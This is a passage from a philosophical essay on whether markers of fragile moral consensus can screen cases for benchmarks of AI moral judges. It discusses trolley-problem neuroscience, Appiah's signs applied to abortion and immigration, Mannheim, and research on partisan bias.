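This is a good reason to ignore facts about comets, but it is less helpful with facts about hens. Many admired people have eaten eggs without giving it any thought, and many others have campaigned against cages. The coder has to decide whom to admire before she can learn from them which facts are relevant, and people in a slaveholding town would have recommended a kindly, churchgoing planter as someone to admire. Kawall also suggests that people who disagree should make sure they all have the same "relevant information", but Firth had avoided the word "relevant".

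Less ambitious theories have the same problem. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined, well-informed bystander with no connection to the people involved. How much the spectator has to know depends on the situation, and Ben-Moshe considers this flexibility a strength. It probably is one for a person thinking over her own conduct, but a coder can't know when to stop reading without deciding which further facts could make a difference.

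### Berker on irrelevant factors

Calling something irrelevant also takes moral judgment. Selim Berker argued this in 2009 about experiments in which Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about trolley problems. Thinking about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley engaged regions associated with emotion more than thinking about diverting the trolley with a switch did. Greene and Peter Singer took such results as a reason to distrust the common verdict that pushing is wrong.

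Berker tried to work out how brain scans could support that conclusion. In the version of the argument he thought most promising, the premises are that people's emotions respond to how close and personal a harm is, and that this closeness makes no moral difference. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which brain scans can't test. Someone has to consider whether killing a man with one's hands is worse than killing him by flipping a switch. Anyone who concludes that it is no worse already has a reason to discount the common verdict, and it hardly matters which part of the brain produced that verdict.

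Rini's point about the dirty desk also applies to influences that seem to improve people's judgment. In *Making Psychology Normatively Significant*, she notes that the claim that people behave more ethically after considering a decision with their eyes closed depends on a moral view about generosity and honesty. She also recalls an interview in which Greene responded to evidence that utilitarian verdicts also go with activity in emotional parts of the brain, though different parts. He defended his preference for those verdicts with the usual utilitarian arguments and gave no theory about which parts of the brain are better.

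Peter Königs (2020) thinks that arguments of this kind achieve little even if everyone accepts that the factor is irrelevant. Some opponents of utilitarianism base their view on general principles and put less trust in their reactions to particular cases, so they need not worry much when an experiment shows that something irrelevant affects those reactions. Likewise, a coder might show that people mind cages less when the hens are ugly. A farmer who approves of cages because he thinks animals exist for human use could agree that looks are irrelevant and still approve of cages.

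Greene later argued that quick, automatic moral reactions are a poor guide to unfamiliar problems. He can argue this without saying which features of a problem matter. It might give a coder reason to distrust a consensus about a new technology, but it would not help her with the planters, who were familiar with slavery.

### Irrelevant by design

At least one recent test of language models relies on this kind of judgment. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a case, without having people or another model mark the answers. They asked a model to list those features, added material that should make no moral difference, and asked again. A good judge should give much the same list both times.

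The researchers selected the 1,000 short cases in MORPH-1K from 4,532 candidates written by a language model, GPT-5.4. The candidates combined moral concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty with four kinds of social setting. The researchers then added noise by putting an unrelated story before the case (such as a picnic or an unpleasant encounter with a drunk), putting the case after an old conversation on another subject, or having GPT-5.4 write extra details into the case itself.

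The researchers tested eight models, using a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 is the closest. When they compared each model's lists with and without noise, the scores averaged between 0.80 and 0.86 over the cases. Lists for unrelated cases set a floor of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, and every average was at least about 0.16 above that model's floor. A much smaller model, included to check that the method could detect failure, scored near or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions.

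The noise did have some effect. The number of features listed changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise (counting pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories separately). Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided up the same content differently, but they concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral shift. They also note that a model giving the same vague list for every case would look perfectly stable, so a high stability score doesn't show that a list is good.

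This test doesn't require anyone to mark the lists, but someone still has to decide which details are morally irrelevant. GPT-5.4 wrote the extra details under instructions to leave the moral problem unchanged. A program then checked that the new version contained a smaller share of morally loaded words. That is weak evidence of irrelevance, since "the sauce contained peanuts" has no moral vocabulary and could matter enormously. Two experts also checked a sample and, after 30 cases, agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

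In one published example, Anika Patel's family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. She wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the same women always end up doing the work. The added details include a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass, and Anika's job as a nurse. It is hard to imagine the spoon affecting anyone's verdict, but her job could. Someone who thinks the people best able to help have the strongest duty to do so might judge her more harshly because of it, while someone else might think that a woman who looks after strangers all week has done her share.

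This probably does little harm to the results. People who disagree about abortion or farming can still agree about spoons and clocks, and one doubtful detail hardly affects the score. If a model lists 12 features of the noisy case, and 11 match the original list at 0.86 while a new one about nursing matches at 0.61, the average is still about 0.84. Nearly everyone shares the researchers' view of what is relevant in cases like this, so a model that passes has not benefited from agreeing with a faction.

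It would be different if the same method covered facts whose moral relevance is disputed. An examiner who thought hens' suffering didn't count could add their broken bones to a case about egg prices and label them noise. A model that mentioned the bones would then lose marks. Two experts who shared her opinion would probably approve the addition. Each detail has only a small effect on the score, which would limit the damage, but a model would also lose few marks for overlooking the fact that mattered most.

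### How much factual error explains

A coder could avoid some of these problems if most moral disagreements came from obvious factual mistakes. Moral realists, who think that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, often say that a disagreement would disappear if both sides knew the facts and reasoned well about them. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call such accounts defusing explanations and doubt that one is available for every disagreement.

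One case comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the American South. They sent employers a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. They had all read the same letter, so a mistake about what happened is unlikely to explain the difference. But they may have disagreed about other facts. For example, a Southern employer might think that a man who ignores such an insult invites worse treatment, and that might be true where the employer lives.

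An older example is harder to explain by a difference in factual beliefs. During fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, Brandt learned that children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults did not see much wrong with this. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain their attitude, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. If he was right, no fact about birds would change the Hopi's verdict, and a coder would have to leave the case in her set or flag it on some other ground.

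Historical moral reversals can also happen without the correction of a factual error. Ben-Moshe quotes Adam Smith's complaint that custom in ancient Greece had made people accept the killing of infants for reasons of remote interest or convenience. Greek parents who left a newborn on a hillside knew that it would probably die. Later generations condemned the practice because they thought differently about what an infant was owed, or perhaps because they were richer. Smith himself was more forgiving of people too poor to feed both themselves and a child. A marker based on factual error would have missed this reversal, even if the coder applying it knew every fact about infants.

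### Values and the facts people see

A coder's values can also affect the factual part of her work. For *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans the same video of a demonstration and asked them to judge, as if they were jurors, how the police had dealt with it. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, while the other half believed they were protesting against the military's ban on openly gay members outside a campus recruitment office.

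Among people who had the same belief about the demonstrators' cause, those with different cultural values disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. People with similar values also disagreed when they had different beliefs about that cause. Everyone had the same evidence, so some must have seen, or remembered, what suited them.

The experiment doesn't show that all of this disagreement was factual, because "threatened" is partly a moral word. Two viewers might agree that a demonstrator stood a metre from a pedestrian and shouted, but disagree about whether this was a threat because they differ over how much shouting people ought to put up with in a free country.

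A coder would face a similar problem in deciding whether a town was mistaken about how strikers behaved on a picket line. An examiner could give her the footage without telling her what the strike was about, and ask for distances and times instead of impressions. This should make her answers about what happened more reliable, but she would still have to decide how close a striker may stand before the distance matters morally.

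### What people would rather not know

Appiah's sign of strategic ignorance also requires a judgment about relevance, because people avoid many facts without being strategically ignorant. A man who refuses to watch a film of heart surgery isn't strategically ignorant about surgery, since the sight of blood has no bearing on whether surgeons should operate. A man who refuses to watch a film about a slaughterhouse may be just as squeamish. To call him strategically ignorant, a coder has to think the film shows something that should affect his opinion of meat. A farmer who thinks animals' pain doesn't count would disagree.

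She might do better to find out why he looks away. If he expects the film to make him feel guilty, he himself seems to think that what it shows is relevant. To rule out squeamishness, she could offer him the same information in a table, showing how often the stunning fails and how long the animals stay conscious. If he reads it without hesitation, he probably just dislikes blood. If he avoids the table too, he may suspect that the figures would trouble him, though he may also find tables dull. This would be weak evidence, but it would be about his standards rather than hers.

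### The defenders' own reasons

Defenders of a practice often say why they approve of it, so a coder can use their own standards more directly by checking the factual claims they cite. If one of those claims turns out to be false, their case is weaker by their own account. The coder does not have to supply a principle linking the claim to the verdict, because the defenders have already done so. John Locke described this way of arguing in the seventeenth century as pressing a man with the consequences of his own principles or concessions.

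John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, used it against the slave trade in a 1788 essay that Ben-Moshe quotes at length. People had often told Newton that Africans deserved little compassion because they had no natural affection, and that parents commonly sold their children and children their parents. He replied that he had never heard of a single instance of either. Others said that African women lacked the finer feelings of civilised people. Newton, who had lived among them, said he had seen many instances of modesty and delicacy that would not have disgraced an Englishwoman.

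Newton's opponents thought that people without family affection deserve less compassion. He could answer them by showing that Africans had such affection, whether or not he agreed about compassion. A coder could use his testimony in the same way, checking it against other witnesses as she would any traveller's report, without relying on her own opinion of slavery.

This also solves the problem with Jefferson's letter. The coder can agree that intelligence has no bearing on anybody's rights and still flag the slavery cases if the planters thought it did. She has to change the marker slightly, so that it applies when an agreement rests on a false belief about a fact that the people who agree consider relevant. To apply it, she has to determine what people believe, whether it is true, and what they think follows from it, which can be difficult but doesn't require a moral judgment.

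An examiner who wanted to use this version of the marker would need more than a tally of answers. She would have to ask her respondents for their reasons, and some of them would give the reason that sounded best. Published defences are also a poor guide to what ordinary townspeople thought.

### When the reason changes

People sometimes keep a verdict after losing their reason for it. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites, at a time when many scientists thought toolmaking set humans apart. Her mentor Louis Leakey joked that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human. People mostly emphasised other differences instead, such as language. This was not necessarily dishonest, since some of them may have realised that toolmaking had never been a good description of what they thought was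 special about people.

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues saw something similar when they interviewed students about a fictional brother and sister who slept together once. Students condemned the act and mentioned the risk of a deformed baby. When the interviewer reminded them that the couple had used contraception, many withdrew that reason, offered others, gave those up too, and still condemned the act. But many people see harm in this story despite its assurances, so some of the students may have had a better reason than they could put into words.

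An examiner could find out how much a consensus depends on a mistake by correcting the mistake and asking people again. Suppose 279 out of 300 respondents, or 93 per cent, approve of cages, and many of them say this is because hens don't mind. The examiner then shows everyone the evidence that hens do mind. If 24 of those who approved change their answer, agreement falls to 85 per cent, which is below a threshold of 90 per cent, so the case leaves the set. If only three do, agreement is still 92 per cent and the case stays.

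| After the correction, a respondent | What this suggests | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it and changes the verdict | The verdict depended on the mistake | Falls |
| Accepts it and relies on another reason given earlier | The mistake was not essential | None |
| Accepts it and produces a new reason | The first reason may have been an excuse, or badly put | None |
| Rejects it | The belief may be protecting the verdict | None |

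This procedure is attractive because only the respondents decide what is relevant. Its weakness is that three of the four reactions leave the case in place, so the test is most likely to keep a bad consensus when people hold it stubbornly. It would drop the slavery cases in a town of open-minded slaveholders, but keep them, with the slaveholders' answers, in a town that dismissed Newton as a liar or kept finding new excuses.

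If the coder therefore decided to flag every case whose defenders keep changing their reasons, the coder would flag some correct verdicts too. Adam Smith argued that free workers cost less in the end than enslaved ones, and opponents of slavery repeated his argument. In 1974 the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed that Southern plantations had in fact been more efficient than free farms. Other historians dispute this, but an abolitionist who believed it would hardly have changed her mind about slavery. She would have given other reasons for opposing it, and the coder would have flagged her verdict along with the planter's.

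A more careful coder could look for objections that the defenders themselves admit. If Fitzhugh granted that misery would count against slavery but answered that enslaved people were happy, he would have no answer left once that claim proved false. The abolitionist may be in the same position if she grants that economic ruin would count against abolition but answers that free labour is cheaper. Most people would say that only her position would survive the loss of its answer, because misery and bondage matter more than the price of cotton. A coder who says so is making a moral judgment of her own, even if it is an easy one today.

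Some defenders of slavery would make no factual mistake for the coder to find. A planter might concede that Africans love their children, that they are as clever as he is, and that slavery makes them miserable, and still say that he bought them and they are his. Even a coder who knew everything about slavery could not use this marker to remove his verdict from the set.

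## Whether every faction can turn the markers against its rivals

Two coders who accept the same markers may still use them against each other's opinions. Something similar happened soon after Appiah published his three signs of coming condemnation in 2010. He applied them to practices including prisons and industrial meat production, and opponents of abortion replied that he had missed the obvious case. Crisis Magazine did so the next day, and Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* said the signs applied most clearly to abortion, which Appiah had not mentioned. These writers did not dispute the signs, and they used them much as he had but reached a different answer.

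### Abortion, sign by sign

Ross Douthat, a conservative New York Times columnist, applies all three signs to abortion in a passage that GOOD quotes. The first sign is that people have already heard the arguments against the practice. This is plainly true of abortion, as Douthat says, but people have also heard the arguments against banning abortion, and those against zoos and homework. The sign fits both sides of any long-running dispute, so his case depends on the other two.

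The second sign is that defenders invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead of answering the moral arguments. Douthat thinks defenders of abortion increasingly argue that it is socially necessary or that a ban would be impractical, and less often that abortion itself is just. His example of an appeal to necessity is the claim that women's equality depends on legal abortion. This differs from asking how anyone could grow cotton without slaves, because equality is a moral value and appealing to it is a moral argument, though one about women and not the fetus. Douthat could answer that an argument that leaves out the fetus misses the main point, but the two sides disagree about whether the fetus is the main point.

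Some defenders have also addressed abortion itself. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person from conception. She then asks the reader to imagine being kidnapped by music lovers and waking up in hospital, connected to a famous violinist whose kidneys have failed. Only the reader has the right blood type, and the violinist will die unless the two stay connected for nine months. Thomson thinks that staying would be kind but that the reader may disconnect, because a right to life does not include a right to use somebody else's body. Critics reply that most pregnancies result from voluntary sex rather than force, and that disconnecting the violinist lets him die, whereas an abortion kills the fetus. A coder who read only philosophy journals would conclude that defenders of abortion offer plenty of moral arguments.

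However, Appiah's sign concerns what defenders tend to say, and most defenders of abortion have never read Thomson. A coder could collect and sort 100 speeches and articles defending abortion. Suppose 30 argue that abortion is permissible in itself, 45 appeal to women's equality, and 25 say that a ban would not work. If appeals to equality count as moral arguments, three-quarters of the defences are moral and the sign is absent. If they count as appeals to necessity, fewer than a third are moral and the sign is present.

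The third sign is strategic ignorance. Douthat's evidence is that opponents of abortion spend a lot of time confronting Americans with ultrasound images and photographs of fetuses. That does not show whether anyone else is avoiding the truth. Mary Gatter and her colleagues reported in 2014 on more than 15,000 visits to Planned Parenthood clinics in Los Angeles, where women could choose whether to look at their ultrasound. About 98 per cent of those who looked went on to have an abortion, compared with 99 per cent of those who did not. These women had already come to a clinic, so we can infer little about the general public, but the figures give no reason to think that most of them would have changed their minds if they had seen the image.

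Other writers applied the signs more loosely. Andrusko's *Future generations will ask, “What were people thinking?!”*, published by National Right to Life News, compares opponents of parental involvement laws to defenders of the British slave trade. Opponents of the laws say that teenagers will simply go to another state, and defenders of the trade said that other countries would carry the slaves if Britain stopped. On the first sign, Andrusko tells his readers that their own work is laying the foundation for abortion's end. He means this as encouragement, but it exposes a weakness in the signs. Campaigners can make an argument familiar by repeating it for years, and they can publish photographs that their opponents will avoid looking at. A patient, well-funded group could therefore make almost any practice show two of the three signs.

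In First Things' *Moral Blind Spots*, Amy Hall proposes an extra sign, the denial that some group of human beings has intrinsic value. She thinks past atrocities had this in common and that Appiah overlooked it. Her sign would help with Prohibition, one of his hard cases, because its supporters were not defending a group whose humanity drinkers denied. But the word "human" rules out industrial meat before anyone has examined how the animals are treated. Hall also hints that her readers will already have a modern blind spot in mind, probably abortion. Her sign does not settle that argument either, because a supporter of abortion rights can say that a ban treats women as less than full human beings.

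### Restrictions on abortion

Supporters of abortion rights can apply Appiah's signs to a ban. They can say that people have heard the arguments against it for generations, that some of its defenders appeal to tradition or to women's nature, and that many defenders would rather not learn what happens to women who cannot get an abortion. They can also apply the fragility markers, saying that women went unheard and that those who agreed with the ban were mistaken about the harm it does.

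The claim that women went unheard is too broad. Women vote, many campaign against abortion, and in many American surveys they have been only a little more likely than men to say it should be legal. The claim makes more sense if it is about women who have had an unwanted pregnancy, and an examiner could find out how many of her respondents have had one. An opponent of abortion would reply that nobody heard the fetus, which again raises the question of who counts as an affected party.

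The claim about harm is easier to investigate. Econlib's post on future condemnation argued that most abortions would be avoidable if mothers put up with "nine months of discomfort and inconvenience" and then chose adoption. A reader objected to this language and asked whether any woman who had been through a pregnancy would describe it that way. The post also said that women who are refused an abortion soon have no more depression or anxiety than those who get one. The Turnaway Study, which followed American women who had sought abortions, did find that the two groups' mental health became similar, but it also found that the women who had been refused got into more financial trouble. Each side can quote the finding that suits it, and a careful coder would report both. But an opponent of abortion could accept both findings and still say that financial trouble does not justify killing.

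Most abortion cases would never reach an American coder, because American opinion is too divided for them to pass a 90 per cent threshold, but they might pass elsewhere. In recent surveys by the Pew Research Center, about 95 per cent of Swedes said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, while roughly nine in ten Nigerians said it should be illegal in all or most. An opponent of abortion would therefore have reason to cite the markers in Sweden and dismiss them in Nigeria, and a supporter would have reason to do the opposite.

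Opinion has also moved in a direction that Douthat did not expect. In 1983, about two-thirds of Irish voters approved a constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two-thirds voted to remove it. Marginal Revolution's *On which issues will we become less moral?* suggested in reply to Douthat that genetic testing might make abortion more accepted elsewhere too. Douthat thinks that technology strongly influences which moral arguments gain ground. In a passage quoted on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he says that the cotton gin set off a wave of arguments for slavery and that the contraceptive pill led millions of people to drop older views about sex. If he is right, a consensus might show every marker and still last for centuries because nobody invents the technology that would undermine it.

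### Immigration in both directions

The Econlib post gives each of three ideologies a candidate for future condemnation: the treatment of animals for liberals, of fetuses for conservatives, and of foreigners for libertarians. On foreigners, it argues that Americans would be outraged if Alabama barred black people from white-collar jobs, yet they accept federal laws that bar Mexican citizens from American jobs altogether. According to IEET, the writer Will Wilkinson likewise expected people in the next century to be appalled by borders and limits on movement.

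A coder who agreed could flag a consensus in favour of strict immigration limits on all three grounds. A survey of citizens omits the people the limits keep out. Some citizens gain from less competition for work. Others may greatly overestimate how much crime immigrants commit.

A coder who favours limits could do the same to a consensus for open immigration among professionals in a rich city. The examiner may have asked few of the low-paid residents who compete with newcomers for jobs and flats. The professionals gain from cheaper childcare and restaurant meals, and they may be mistaken about the effect on wages. One reader of the Econlib post also thought that when rich countries attract the best people from poor ones, those left behind suffer.

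Economists have argued for decades about whether immigration lowers wages. In 1980 some 125,000 Cubans arrived in Florida in the Mariel boatlift, and about half settled in Miami. David Card found in 1990 that this had almost no effect on the wages of less skilled workers there. In 2017 George Borjas reexamined the episode, looking at men who had not finished high school, and found that their wages fell steeply. Other economists attributed that fall to a change in who was included in a small sample, so a coder on either side could cite a respectable economist.

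### The symmetry argument

These examples suggest an argument against using the markers at all.

1. Every side can cite the markers against its rivals.
2. A sign that people can cite against everyone distinguishes nothing.
3. So the markers are useless.

The first premise is close to the truth. One reader of the Econlib post listed 19 practices that future generations might condemn, including patents, Chinese medicine and uncontrolled pet breeding. Two other readers argued about climate change. One thought future generations would be horrified if people did too little to prevent it, and the other thought they would be horrified if people made the world poorer to stop a few degrees of warming.

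The second premise is mistaken because making a charge doesn't prove it. After a collision, each driver can accuse the other of speeding, and both would do so whether or not it was true, so their accusations are useless as evidence. If a camera shows that one was doing 30 miles an hour and the other 52, that reading is evidence of who was speeding, even though both drivers made the same accusation.

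The same holds for a set of 100 cases in which later generations will reverse 20 verdicts. If somebody brings a charge against every case, a coder who believes every charge learns nothing about which verdicts will be reversed. But suppose she checks the charges and upholds 15 against verdicts that will be reversed and 16 against the rest. Nearly half of the verdicts she flags will be reversed, compared with a fifth of all 100, so the markers are useful even though every faction has used them.

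Americans of both parties accuse each other of spreading falsehoods. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied posts flagged as misleading on the social network X. Its Community Notes program flags a post only when users with diverse views agree that it is misleading. The program flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. Users may still overlook some falsehoods, and people who usually disagree can make the same mistake. But if mutual accusation always made it impossible to tell the sides apart, the numbers of flagged posts should have been much closer to equal.

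But misleading posts are easier to check than moral agreements. In the disputes over abortion and immigration, a coder can settle only part of the question by checking.

| The charge | What she can check | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A consensus for abortion ignored fetuses | Whether anyone spoke for them | Whether they have interests that count |
| A consensus for a ban ignored women with unwanted pregnancies | How many of them the examiner asked | Whether their stake outweighs the fetus's |
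| A consensus for strict immigration limits ignored foreigners | Whether the examiner asked any | Whether a country owes them a say in who enters |
| A consensus for open immigration ignored low-paid residents | How many of them the examiner asked | How far a loss of wages entitles them to object |

On each of these issues, both charges may pass the part of the check that doesn't require moral judgment. The examiner in Stockholm did not hear from any fetuses, and the one in Lagos may have heard from very few women who wanted an abortion. When both charges pass, the symmetry argument is right about that issue, because what remains is the original moral dispute. The markers are therefore weakest in the disputes where factions are most eager to use them. The symmetry argument fails when both sides accept a test that can settle the charge. If one side says that only landlords answered a question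 about eviction, the other can produce the list of respondents, and one of them will have to back down.

### Mannheim on unmasking

The sociologist Karl Mannheim described a similar exchange of accusations in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). He distinguished two ways of distrusting an opponent. The first is to suspect that a particular claim is a cover for an interest, as when a mill owner says that long hours keep his workers out of trouble. The two sides can still argue, because they agree on what would show the claim to be false. The second is to treat an opponent's whole way of thinking as a product of his social position, which leaves little point in answering anything he says.

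Marxists had used the second kind of distrust effectively against the middle classes. Mannheim pointed out that others could use it against Marxists too, and that by his time every party had learned to unmask the others. He thought that seeing every opponent's ideas explained away had made people lose confidence in human thought in general.

The markers can lead to either kind of distrust. A coder who says that the planters were wrong about how enslaved people felt is making a specific claim, which she can support with testimony. If she says that planters could not reason clearly about slavery because they were planters, a planter can answer that she can't either, because she is a Northern schoolteacher. Her second claim might well be true, but it contains nothing that anyone can check.

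Mannheim's solution was to have people apply the analysis to themselves. If everyone's thinking reflects their social position, pointing this out no longer refutes anybody, and how it happens becomes a subject for research, which he called the sociology of knowledge. He denied that this was relativism, because a view from one position can be accurate but partial, like a view of a landscape from one hill. He hoped that intellectuals, who came from different classes and were only loosely attached to any of them, could combine these views into a fuller one.

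The first half of this is good advice for a coder, because her flags are easier to trust if she also flags some verdicts she accepts. Frank Lantz, another reader of the Econlib post, made a similar point, saying that the exercise has value only if people name practices they do not currently think are wrong. Few of the other readers named any, although one said that thinking this way had helped make him a vegan and that he still supported abortion rights.

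The second half looks less plausible now. Intellectuals have careers, incomes and friends to protect, and education does not detach people from politics. In 1931, two years after Mannheim's book appeared, the Nazi students' league took control of Germany's national student union. An examiner who hired only professors as coders, on the ground that they stood above the factions, would have to convince every faction that they did.

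### Equal bias in the laboratory

A defender of the symmetry argument could say that checking changes nothing because all sides are equally biased when they check. There is good evidence on part of this claim. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, first asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was much more biased.

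The researchers then combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants. In each experiment, people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated the methods of studies that differed only in whether the death penalty appeared to deter murder. In another, Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy, believing either that Democrats in Congress supported it or that Republicans did. A person without partisan bias would give the same rating either way.

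Ditto and colleagues found that politics biased the ratings of liberals and conservatives by about the same amount. They measured the bias as a correlation, in which 0 would mean that politics made no difference to the ratings. The average was 0.235 for liberals (95 per cent confidence interval 0.192 to 0.276) and 0.255 for conservatives (0.205 to 0.304). When they compared the two groups within each experiment, the average difference was 0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ratings of scientific data were about as biased as ratings of other information.

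Liberals and conservatives can be equally biased on average and still differ greatly in particular disputes. In a study of health care policy, bias was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In another study, which covered several social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals and −0.201 for conservatives, who on balance preferred the material that favoured the other side. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference between the groups could be as large as about 0.175 in either direction, depending on the study. In the only three experiments on abortion, liberals showed somewhat more bias than conservatives, but three experiments are too few to show that this was more than chance.

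In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) rejected the whole conclusion. They argued that the original researchers had picked topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that systematically hid differences between the two sides. They also denied that the behaviour was irrational, and said that discussing bias makes no sense without some standard of accuracy. They read other research as showing that habits of good reasoning are more common among liberals.

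Their point about rationality deserves an answer, because people should judge new evidence partly by what they already know. A chemist who reads that water boils at 50°C at sea level is right to suspect the thermometer. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues reply that Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, separates a person's earlier confidence from the strength of the new evidence. The rule multiplies the earlier odds by that strength, but it does not make the strength depend on whether the evidence is welcome.

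Two people can read the same good study and still disagree without either being biased. Suppose the study shows that the death penalty deters murder, and one reader begins 80 per cent confident that it does and the other 20 per cent. If both accept that such a result is three times as likely if the death penalty deters murder as if it doesn't, the first ends at 92 per cent and the second at 43. The second reader would be biased if they called the methods sloppy but would have praised them had the result gone the other way. The experiments were meant to detect this kind of bias, and Ditto and colleagues left out studies that had measured only people's general opinions afterwards.

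This reply does not cover everything, since the chemist is right to use her earlier beliefs to judge the quality of the evidence. Ditto and colleagues concede that people may sensibly rely on a trusted party's endorsement when they know little about a policy. But other experiments are hard to explain this way. In one, people counted the same ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate but not if it was for the opponent. In another, they thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. When Ditto and colleagues described results like these to 401 Americans recruited online, more than 90 per cent called each of them bias, whatever their politics.

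The ballot experiment also answers Baron and Jost's last point. Even someone who doesn't know whether the mark is a valid vote can see that it can't be valid for one candidate and invalid for the other. Their complaint about the choice of topics is harder to assess. The experiments covered gun control, welfare, health care, immigration, global warming and many other subjects, but nobody can list every political topic and draw a fair sample. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* still reports no consensus on whether liberals are as ready as conservatives to reject unwelcome science.

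### Equal bias and unequal error

Even if the sides are equally biased, they may not be equally wrong. Ditto et al. themselves insist on distinguishing bias, which concerns how people process information, from accuracy, which concerns whether they reach the truth.

Suppose that 60 per cent of caged hens in some country break a bone. Animal campaigners read reports that give the correct figure, but they raise it by ten points because a higher figure suits them. Farmers read a trade magazine that gives a figure of 30 per cent, and they lower it by ten points. The campaigners therefore believe 70 per cent and the farmers 20. Both groups are equally biased, but the farmers' error is four times as large. If the magazine had reported 70 per cent, the farmers' bias would have led them to the correct figure.

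Factions often read different things. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that more than 90 per cent of the articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 American elections favoured Donald Trump. People who saw more of those articles could end up believing more falsehoods without being more gullible than anyone else. Planters and abolitionists may well have been equally inclined to believe whatever helped their cause, but the planters were the ones who were wrong about whether enslaved people were happy.

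If the two sides were roughly equally biased, a coder could not claim to be impartial merely because of the side she is on. Her sense that her rivals are the biased ones would also be nearly worthless as evidence, since they feel the same about her. But it would not follow that the two sides' charges are equally sound, or that anyone who upholds one must uphold the other. Ditto and colleagues add that we cannot infer from psychological equivalence whether the two sides' positions are morally equivalent.

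### Lobbying over flagged cases

So far the factions have had reason to care about flags only as a way of criticising each other. Screening would give them another reason, because an AI judge that shares a group's dissenting opinion would no longer lose marks for it once the case is flagged.

In the ten-case test, J1 dissents on farm animals, J2 on abortion and J3 on promises. J1 and J2 might each have an organised group supporting them. If a group can get its own pair of cases flagged by lobbying, the scores are as follows.

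| | J2's supporters do nothing | J2's supporters lobby |
|---|---|---|
| J1's supporters do nothing | J1 80%, J2 80%, J3 80% | J1 75%, J2 100%, J3 75% |
| J1's supporters lobby | J1 100%, J2 75%, J3 75% | J1 100%, J2 100%, J3 67% |

Each group does better by lobbying, whatever the other group does. If both lobby, neither has reason to complain, but people who wanted a certificate that covered farm animals and abortion are worse off.

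Getting a case flagged is also easier than changing its expected answer, because a group only has to convince a coder that the agreement looks shaky, rather than win over most of the public. A tobacco company executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was his industry's product, because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public had heard. A group could likewise pay for a survey showing that some affected party felt ignored, or pay an expert to question a fact the majority relied on.

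Companies that build AI moral judges would have the same motive. Suppose the pass mark is 85 per cent and a judge fails by giving the expected answer in 82 of 100 cases. If its developer can get four of the 18 cases it got wrong flagged and removed, its score rises to 82 out of 96, a little over 85 per cent, and it passes without having improved. A competitor could try to get cases removed that the judge had answered as expected. Losing one such case would lower a score of 85 out of 100 to 84 out of 99, just below the pass mark.

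Requiring evidence for each charge would discourage frivolous ones, but it would favour groups that can afford to collect evidence. J3 does worse whenever anyone else lobbies successfully, and it has no organised group to speak for it. Dissenters whom later generations admire have often started in that position. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest to their fellow Quakers against slavery. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to deal with and passed it on, and the higher meetings declined to act. If an examiner had been screening cases in Pennsylvania that year, the slave traders could have sent her far more evidence than those four men could.

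## Markers defined without moral terms

To apply any of the markers discussed so far, a coder has to decide who counts, who is entitled to a gain or which facts matter. An examiner could try to avoid these questions by asking only whether a consensus is likely to change, which pollsters can eventually check. If some measurable feature of an opinion tends to come before a change, a coder can look for it without judging whether the opinion is right.

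Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson proposed such a feature in 2019. They argued that public opinion moves towards whichever side of an issue people can more easily defend by talking about harm and fairness. They tested this on 74 moral issues in the General Social Survey, which has run in the United States since 1972.

### Counting arguments

To find out which side that is, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list of very general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", each person ticks those that apply to their own answer. They then go through the list again and tick those they would expect from someone who had answered the other way. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2019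 study used 15 arguments, three each for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

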